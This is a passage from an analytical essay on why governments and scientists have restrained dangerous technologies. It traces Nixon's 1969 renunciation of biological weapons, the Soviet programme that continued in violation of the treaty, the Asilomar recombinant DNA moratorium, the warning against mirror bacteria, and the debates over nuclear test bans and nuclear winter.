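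These denials do show a change in what states feel able to defend. The United States used tear gas openly in Vietnam and argued that the law allowed it. The 1993 convention forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare, and Russia, accused of much the same practice, does not claim a right to it. If the norm had lost all force, governments would not need to work so hard to conceal what they do. But their embarrassment does not make the other side's soldiers any safer, and a norm that changes only what governments admit has failed at its main purpose. Russia does seem to be facing some consequences for its conduct. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia (UNN, 2026, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*). The vote count does not show how many states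 opposed it because of gas and how many because of the invasion itself.

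## Biological weapons: the American renunciation of 1969 and the Soviet programme that followed

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms make, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The Geneva Protocol covered both gas and biological weapons but left states free to stockpile them. The United States had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and ordered plans to dispose of the stocks, although no other state had promised to do the same. The government has since declassified many of the papers, so historians can compare what officials said privately with what they told the public.

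### The review of 1969

On 30 April 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), an annotated collection of the documents, reports that he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed and commissioned the study in May. The Pentagon was slow to contribute, and the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists an extension of the deadline to October. Meanwhile, the president's panel of scientific advisers recommended giving up offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks.

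In October the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) summarised the case for and against biological weapons. A small quantity of agent was cheap and could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Retaliation would be slow, because the victim would have to detect the attack, counterattack and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility" and that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political damage.

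The staff saw one possible use for agents that disable people but usually don't kill them: a first strike on a poorly defended "third world" enemy that could not escalate. Kissinger's paper for the president warned that most nations would consider such a strike contrary to international law. So the low estimate of military utility rested on existing norms as well as technical judgment. Those norms made the most promising use of biological weapons politically damaging, much as the stigma on gas had kept it out of military planning.

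At a meeting on 30 October, Kissinger asked the group to consider biological weapons separately from chemical ones (minutes published by the Nixon Library, 2019). He eventually gave Nixon four choices: keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, do research for attack and defence, or do research for defence only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the last option, while allowing enough offensive research to avoid technological surprise. Kissinger recommended it too.

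The NSC met on 18 November. Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. In them, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, treated biological weapons as inexpensive insurance. Agents and delivery systems cost about $7 million a year, and Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but if it closed, reopening would take two or three years. Since nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had, Wheeler wanted to keep the stocks and the option of making more. He later conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

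Laird wanted to protect the chemical weapons. He told the meeting that chemical weapons deterred enemies and biological weapons did not, and that people who opposed biological weapons also turned against chemical ones. The Pentagon could hope to save its chemical weapons, which it valued more, by giving up biological weapons and insisting that the two were separate subjects. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, added that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. Nobody in the minutes argued that spreading disease was wrong. Nixon called the subject "difficult and unpleasant" and said that the public relations were very important.

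### Meselson's argument from spread

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made a different self-interested argument, about what other countries would learn from American weapons. He had begun working on the subject in 1963 as a summer consultant to the government's arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled asking a colonel at Fort Detrick why the United States made anthrax. The colonel said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to stop, because it was in the United States' interest that few other countries could afford strategic weapons.

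The argument depends on biological weapons being more useful to poor countries than to nuclear powers. A country with nuclear weapons can already destroy an enemy's cities, so biological weapons add little to its power. A poor country may have no other way to threaten killing on that scale. If the United States develops a reliable biological weapon and treats it as an ordinary part of its arsenal, it shows such countries that the weapon works and makes it more respectable to own, which helps its weaker rivals far more than it helps the United States.

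On the day Laird asked for his review, Meselson made part of this case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. In the version printed as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he called it "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power with germs, because germs cannot damage missiles and the survivors could still fire those missiles. Senator Stuart Symington objected that the victim might not know who had attacked. Meselson replied that the attacker could not count on that, and would face an undamaged nuclear force if the victim guessed correctly. He agreed with another senator that a country without nuclear arms might find biological weapons useful for retaliation.

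A weapon that adds nothing to a nuclear arsenal may still attract a government without one, even if it works only some of the time, so other countries might copy a weapon that the Pentagon considered too unreliable. A stronger objection than unreliability is that other countries could develop biological weapons without an American example. Meselson answered in the interview that the limiting step in the spread of such weapons is somebody's decision to have them. If he is right, the strongest state's behaviour matters even when the science is widely available, although that is hard to prove.

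Meselson had unusual access to the people making the decision. He knew Kissinger from Harvard and gave him papers on the subject after Nixon's election. In July 1969 Meselson and the chemist Paul Doty chaired a meeting of experts attended by Michael Guhin, who handled the issue on Kissinger's staff. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that participants thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent and were interested in a proposal for a unilateral American ban.

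It is less clear that the argument from spread decided the matter. It does not appear in the biological part of Kissinger's November paper or in the minutes of the NSC meeting, although some later accounts say it was in the longer interagency report. When Meselson asked by phone on 25 November whether his paper had been useful, Kissinger said yes, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. A note of the call is in the same archive file as Slater's letter. Kissinger was praising the paper's political value, and his answer doesn't show that its reasoning changed anyone's mind.

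Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, nevertheless thought fear of their spread to other countries was a plausible motive. He argued in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that secret American field trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. On his reading, the renunciation sent poorer countries the misleading message that biological weapons were not worth the effort. If so, some officials' statements that the weapons had little use were partly for show. But the NSC staff expressed the same doubts in top secret papers, so they probably did believe the weapons were of little use to the United States.

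### What the public heard, and what protest achieved

Nixon's public statement put the moral argument first. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. His advisers had also called the weapons uncontrollable, but in private they were making a military argument, that a commander could not rely on them. Nixon touched on military concerns in public too, assuring Americans that the decision would not leave them vulnerable to surprise.

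Public anger was already considerable. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep had died near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, apparently from a nerve agent released in a test. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and critics at home and abroad called this chemical warfare. Tucker's 2002 article *A Farewell to Germs* emphasises that television reports in early 1969 brought the weapons programmes to wider attention.

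Protest explains the timing of Nixon's decision much better than its content. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism, but Nixon did not give up the things people were protesting about. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, although the sheep had died of a chemical agent, and he continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Protest also made the renunciation attractive, because Nixon could win credit for peacemaking by giving up something his own officials considered nearly worthless. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, in which Nixon has Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much.

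Reputational pressure had a clearer effect three months later, when officials had to decide about toxins, which are poisons such as botulinum made by living things. Chemists can also synthesise some of them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep every option, while the Defense Department wanted to allow only synthesised toxins. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper recommending a complete ban. One passage, about the president's credibility, drew on a newspaper editorial that asked how he could now accept botulism. According to the Statecraft interview, Kissinger told Meselson afterwards that only this passage had mattered to Nixon. This is a second-hand recollection from decades later, but it fits Nixon's decision in February 1970 to renounce all toxin weapons. The military stakes were small, and keeping toxins would have made his November promise look insincere.

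### A treaty without inspection

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the summer of 1969. Kissinger's November paper noted that the draft did not provide for on-site inspection and relied on UN agencies to investigate after a complaint. No American agency wanted to accept it as it stood. Nixon endorsed its principles and said the United States would seek the necessary safeguards.

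The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it agreed to a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and storing biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, and requires members to destroy or convert any weapons they have. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until December 1974, and the convention came into force in March 1975.

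Washington could accept this because it had judged itself better off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them, since nuclear weapons would deter an attack. A government that saw real military value in such weapons faced a different choice. In the first reciprocity example given earlier, restraint is worthwhile if a state values next year at least half as much as this one, but that assumes the other side notices cheating at once. If the other side has only a one in ten chance of noticing each year, the threshold rises to about nine tenths.

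### Why the Soviet Union continued

The Soviet Union signed the convention, served as one of its three official depositaries, and enlarged its weapons programme. In 1973–74 it created Biopreparat, which worked under civilian cover alongside the military laboratories. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It produced anthrax and smallpox for use in war and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but he later led the investigation that showed the victims had been downwind of the plant.

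Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe that the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a deception. They had some grounds for suspicion. Scientists who design vaccines and detectors need to know how an attack would work, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's decision into effect, permitted research into offensive methods where defence required it. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept toxins and 100 grams of anthrax in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. Wampler suggests that such revelations helped to motivate the Soviet programme, though this one came too late to explain the founding of Biopreparat. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the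 FBI fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American programme, which would have encouraged the disbelief.

Disbelief in the American renunciation only partly explains why the Soviet programme continued. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and came away convinced that the United States had no offensive programme, but by his account officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that it did. By then there were other reasons to continue. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and military money helped to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin's government had crippled. Soviet biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering while their government was paying for work on its military uses.

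Soviet planners also valued the weapons differently from American analysts, who had considered them redundant in a nuclear war. The Soviet planners prepared to use them in such a war, against cities and survivors. Meselson's reasoning should in principle have applied to the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads and its own interest in keeping cheap weapons from its neighbours. But because a secret programme would not make the weapons seem acceptable to other countries, the Soviet Union could sign the convention to discourage them from acquiring biological weapons and still keep its own. Meselson's argument therefore gave Moscow a reason to support the treaty, but much less reason to obey it.

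The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and in 2024 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme. If American restraint had depended on reciprocity, the discovery of cheating on this scale should have ended it. The United States spent more on defence against biological attack but did not resume making the weapons. The norm against biological weapons had grown stronger by then and may have contributed, but the judgement of 1969 would have been enough, because it did not depend on the Soviet Union stopping.

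## The recombinant DNA moratorium: conscience, liability and the threat of legislation

In 1974, five years after the United States gave up a weapon that its own officials thought nearly worthless, molecular biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments that many of them badly wanted to do. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. Inside a bacterium, the combined DNA multiplies along with its host, so researchers can study a gene or use the bacterium to make a product such as insulin.

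Scientists acted before states did. They had to persuade one another to stop, and governments then had to decide whether the scientists' own rules were enough.

### A phone call and a letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer if SV40 could cause it in people.

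Berg was indignant. In the Science History Institute's podcast documentary *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Mertz recalls him asking, "Who is this kook?" But he consulted colleagues. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remembered agreeing with him that the hazard was improbable but that they couldn't rule it out. Berg later said he would have taken the risk if only he had been exposed to it, but doubted he had the right to impose it on the people around him. That autumn he postponed the experiment.

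Conscience explains this decision better than it explains any other in the case. No rule forbade the experiment, and the public had not heard of it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether the episode held lessons for reducing the risks of AI. It quotes an interview in which Mertz said she had thought about the atomic bomb and did not want to be responsible for even a minute chance of killing a million people. In the 2025 documentary she mainly remembered her disappointment, and said the decision had been above her pay grade. Pollack acknowledged that he was free to worry about the new method because his research did not depend on it, and thought he would probably have found a reason not to worry if it had.

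At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, scientists disagreed about how much risk they could impose on others. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame.

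Meanwhile, an enzyme isolated in 1972 had made DNA much easier to join. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described what the enzyme could do, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. In the "Berg letter", published in *Science* that July, eleven scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. They also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

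The signatories asked for less than some of them thought wise. Baltimore explained that they chose experiments whose dangers were obvious enough for colleagues to accept a pause without much thought, and left out others that needed more convoluted arguments. Many scientists still protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Some gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues around the world a 16-page memorandum endorsing the letter's aims and promising to stop experiments he had already begun.

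Circumstances as well as conscience supported the moratorium. The field was small, most of its leading members knew one another, and NIH paid for much of their work. The pause also suited competitors, because none of them would fall behind while all of them stopped. Cheating would have been hard to hide, since scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states were signing in the same years, lacked this safeguard because a government can benefit from a secret weapon.

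### The last evening at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. The fullest short account is by Donald Fredrickson, who used the conference tapes and interviewed participants. He was not a neutral historian, because he became director of NIH later that year and was responsible for the rules that followed.

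For three days agreement looked unlikely. One working group proposed a detailed system of precautions, but when Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted to having too little. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the group's proposed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, helped the meeting towards agreement by promoting "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers could then resume work without relying only on sealed rooms and careful technique.

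The lawyers spoke on the evening of 26 February. Daniel Singer, who chaired the session, praised the scientists for taking responsibility but told them that the public was paying for the research and would want a say. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania said that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on taking part. In an interview with Michigan Public (2025), he recalled the warning that if the scientists did not take the lead, others who knew and cared less about the field "would step in".

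Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, had written to Berg to ask for a place on the programme. He explained that if somebody fell ill, a court might find a laboratory negligent, or hold it strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for the harm however careful it had been. Injured staff could also claim compensation. Dworkin then mentioned, almost in passing, that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules, because the Labor Department enforced workplace safety law. The scientists were used to NIH, whose committees consisted largely of people like themselves. They came back to the Labor Department several times before the discussion ended late that night.

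Dworkin wrote afterwards that a legal audience would have found his points elementary, but that the scientists found them "novel, shocking and frightening". He was judging his own talk, but Berg also called the session the turning point of the meeting. Berg recalled the lawyers warning Watson that people could close down Cold Spring Harbor if anything went wrong. Scientists who had wanted to carry on now felt they could not go home without making a recommendation.

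The organisers worked through the night on a draft. They had wanted to avoid a formal vote because they expected to lose it. The next morning Brenner forced a decision by asking the participants whether they agreed that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority did. They then argued over particular precautions until the lunch bell rang, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who protested that he could not support a text he had not seen. The majority was also less united than it looked, since it included Anderson, who remained a severe critic of the meeting and voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

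The vote ended a moratorium, so it is not straightforward evidence of restraint. The lawyers had persuaded people who were eager to resume their work to accept rules, but they had not persuaded anyone to stop. Dworkin's talk made disagreement look dangerous, but it did not produce the rules, since the working groups had drafted most of the precautions before he spoke.

Fear of lawsuits gave each laboratory a reason to take care, and agreed precautions would help it show that it had. The scientists also feared outside control, so the whole profession had a reason to agree quickly, because a divided conference would invite politicians to decide. Fredrickson emphasises the fear of outside control, describing how the scientists united to show that they could finish what they had begun. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, on whom Grace relies heavily, concluded that personal liability was the social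 issue that worried participants most. Both fears came from the same talk, so their separate effects are difficult to measure.

Fear of outside control could also be an argument against precautions. On the second day, Lederberg warned that strict recommendations might become legislation, and he later voted no. On the opening morning, Baltimore had used the same fear to argue for agreeing on precautions. He told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to, an argument the lawyers made more convincing.

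Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who favoured more caution, complained that colleagues were worrying about being sued for causing cancer rather than about causing it. His complaint fits the sequence of events. Conscience started the process in 1971 and was probably the main reason for the 1974 letter, when no legislature was threatening to act. By the end of the conference, self-interest was doing more than conscience to persuade reluctant scientists.

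### Governments adopt the scientists' rules

In the summer of 1974, before Asilomar, the French government's research agency used its reviews of grant applications to impose a pause like the one in the Berg letter. Britain set up a working party, led by Lord Ashby and including Brenner, to consider how British science should respond. Britain later gave its controls the force of law. By 1990 an expert committee was advising the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and British biologists were under the kind of authority that had alarmed the Americans at Asilomar.

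In the United States, the new NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules. Forty-eight biologists petitioned NIH over a later draft, complaining that the committee had weakened the safety standards. NIH published full guidelines in June 1976, which matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on leaving (P4). The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

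A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grant, even though they were not law. Baltimore estimated that NIH then provided more than 90 per cent of the money for such research. The government could therefore restrain most of the field without legislation, and the scientists' own committees could still relax the rules as evidence came in.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, outsiders stepped in, as the lawyers had predicted. The city council held hearings in the summer of 1976 on research at Harvard and MIT. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, defended the guidelines at the hearings. The council nonetheless banned the research for three months, extended the ban to six, and set up a review board with a majority of non-scientists.

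Members of Congress proposed national controls, and Berg spent a lot of time in Washington arguing against them. He remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted he knew no chemistry but called the research "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country" and wanted to prohibit it. None of the federal bills became law.

Berg attributed the bills' failure to money. He said the picture changed with the founding of Genentech, which Boyer started in 1976 to make drugs with the new technique, and with its first sale of shares. Once the technology promised to become an industry, prohibiting it looked like "shooting yourself in the foot". This is plausible, since a legislator risks little by voting against a hypothetical epidemic until the same vote also threatens jobs and medicines. But the dates don't entirely fit. Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, and NIH had begun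 to relax its guidelines by the end of 1978. Scientists had also become less worried. A 1977 conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Leading researchers testified against the bills, and the guidelines allowed Congress to believe that somebody was already dealing with the problem. Opposition to the bills was probably already succeeding when commercial prospects strengthened it.

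Commercial gain weakened support for a ban more than it weakened support for precautions. The guidelines did not bind private companies, yet Berg thought that companies followed them more strictly than almost any university. Their plants were in residential areas, and if neighbours had caught a firm ignoring the rules, it might have faced pickets and closure. A company with money to spend could build a secure laboratory for less than it risked losing.

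When the scientists met at Asilomar, Stanford and the University of California had already applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique, which eventually earned about $255 million. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, which summarises Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), reports that an organiser from Stanford, evidently Berg, knew about the application and kept quiet. He had no part in the invention, but he feared that the news would make the conference look like an attempt to remove obstacles to profit. His silence may have saved the meeting, but it also meant that participants judged one another's motives without a fact that many would have thought relevant.

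### What the organisers left out

The organisers limited the conference to accidental hazards. They excluded biological weapons, human genetic engineering and commercial uses, although one working group warned about military applications and recommended a treaty to ban them. The stated reason for leaving out weapons was that the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. The Soviet delegation included scientists who concealed their links to their government's weapons programme.

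Critics objected at the time and have continued to object. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the moratorium continue until the public could take part in the decision. Participants at the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Krimsky later pointed out that most participants came from fields that stood to benefit from the research, and that the organisers had not invited environmental groups or specialists in workers' health. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright calls the conference "an inherently political event" that supported an earlier decision to leave control to NIH and voluntary rules. On her account, the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions for the plan to work.

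Berg and Baltimore agreed that the narrow agenda was essential to the result, but regarded it as good judgement. Scientists could settle how to contain a bacterium, but not whether people should redesign their children. Berg noted that later conferences on embryonic stem cells failed because participants disagreed about when life begins. Krimsky himself accepted that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issues. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's main legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, not its particular rules. But because the model depends on setting aside the deepest moral objections, we can't tell from Asilomar whether those objections would have moved anyone.

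### The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024 another group of scientists asked their colleagues to refrain from creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. The warning appeared in *Science*, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists behind it.

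The scientists argued that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, animals and plants, with no way to remove them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. They did not ask to end research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines.

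This demand went further than the Berg letter's. In 1974 scientists asked for time to find safe ways of working, and most expected to resume. The 2024 group did not think that better containment would be enough. Their demand was also easier to accept, because few researchers had a project to abandon. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that mirror life may become possible in ten to thirty years.

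Scientists broadly agree that mirror life is dangerous, but they agree less about what to do. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said that almost everyone thinks creating it is "a very, very bad idea", but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Some researchers have campaigned for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Others are not convinced that it is time for a ban. One difficulty is deciding where to stop the research, because the methods for making larger mirror molecules are also steps towards a mirror cell.

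In July 2026 the American government, which funds much of the world's biological research, issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes germs or other biological agents more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's announcement of the policy (2026), the agency's director justified it by citing the danger to American lives and to the nation.

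These are self-interested reasons for a state, although protecting lives is a moral aim too. It is harder to say how much the scientists' warning contributed. The policy came out of a long dispute over research on dangerous viruses, which the Covid-19 pandemic had intensified, and only one line of the policy covers mirror organisms. Officials seem to have added them to a category of dangers that they had already decided to condemn. That made the prohibition easier to obtain but also tied it to a disputed policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the rules might prove either too loose or too strict in practice.

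The same article reports that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research. The American policy works through conditions on federal funding, as NIH's 1976 guidelines did, so it cannot stop a company or private foundation that takes no federal money. According to its text, closing that gap would require legislation. In the 1970s companies feared their neighbours, so they followed rules that did not bind them. Nobody knows whether companies would do the same with mirror bacteria, because none yet expects to make money from them.

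## Nuclear weapons: arguments from survival and a ban without the nuclear powers

When the United States gave up biological weapons, its officials thought them nearly worthless, but officials in nuclear-armed states generally regard nuclear weapons as their best protection against attack. Arguments for restraint have had to overcome that belief. Governments have accepted limits on testing and on the size of their arsenals, but nine states still have nuclear weapons. None has used one in war since August 1945.

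### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died that September. Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. People far from any test site soon had reason to worry too, because strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones. Scientists in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

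Fallout gave governments a self-interested reason to stop testing, because it harmed their own citizens. The argument was moral when people made it on behalf of Marshall Islanders, Japanese fishermen or children not yet born. President Kennedy made the moral argument in a televised address in July 1963. He conceded that the extra cancers might seem few compared with those from natural causes, but said "it is not a statistical issue".

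Public alarm over nuclear testing first produced a pause. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it was stopping. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, worried privately that continued testing was hurting his country's standing abroad. By November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. Reputational pressure had helped to start the pause but couldn't sustain it once a nuclear power saw more to gain from testing.

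Less than two years later the same three governments signed a treaty. Public concern about heavy fallout from the new tests was still part of the reason, but the superpowers' interests had changed more. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and given them a reason to ease tension. Kennedy also feared the spread of the bomb, and in March 1963 he said that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. China was close to its first test. When Averell Harriman went to Moscow that July to negotiate, he had instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

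The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. This scope is consistent with concern about fallout, because underground tests release little radioactivity. It is also consistent with concern about cheating, because each side could detect tests above ground from a distance, while detecting underground tests might require inspections, and the two sides could not agree how many.

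The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban treaty than before it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the government keep up a vigorous underground testing programme and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and the protest movement shrank. Public alarm had made atmospheric testing unacceptable, but not the weapons themselves. That alarm best explains why governments began to talk in the 1950s, while the superpowers' wish to ease tension and slow the spread of the bomb best explains why they agreed in 1963.

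France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Their citizens were exposed to fallout too, but both countries were still building their arsenals and had more to lose from a ban. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, when Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and then moved its tests underground. China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

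### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, among them Richard Turco and the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper in *Science* known by their initials as TTAPS. They argued that smoke might be the worst effect of a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot above the level at which rain normally washes it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground dark and cold. They calculated that an exchange of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons might have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities.

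Sagan concluded in *Foreign Affairs* that a successful first strike could be suicide even if the victim never fired back, because nuclear winter would ruin the attacker's own harvests. In the earlier model of reciprocity, this would push T, the payoff from cheating, below R, the payoff when both sides hold back. Restraint would then be the better choice however little the state cared about the future, even without a threat of retaliation. If leaders believed this, it would be among the strongest self-interested arguments for restraint.

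Other scientists soon disputed the size of the effect. The TTAPS calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model, in which heat from the oceans moderated the cold and rain removed more of the smoke. They found much milder and shorter cooling, and considered the end of humanity extremely improbable. They still thought the effect could do harm, since a few cold weeks in the growing season can destroy a crop. But a bad harvest somewhere was not enough to support Sagan's political argument, which depended on near certainty that the attacker would be ruined.

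Sagan's credibility suffered in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to have that effect. Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that soot from a large nuclear war could stay aloft for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would climb, and nobody can test either by experiment.

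Evidence that nuclear winter changed American policy is thin. Congress required the Defense Department to report on the subject, and in March 1985 the department accepted that the effect might be real. It concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already favoured. President Reagan took the idea more seriously. In an interview that February, he compared it to the summer snow that had followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. However, he had disliked nuclear weapons long before anyone suggested that soot from a nuclear war could cool the climate. The argument was also compatible with policies its supporters opposed, such as building smaller and more accurate warheads that would start fewer fires.

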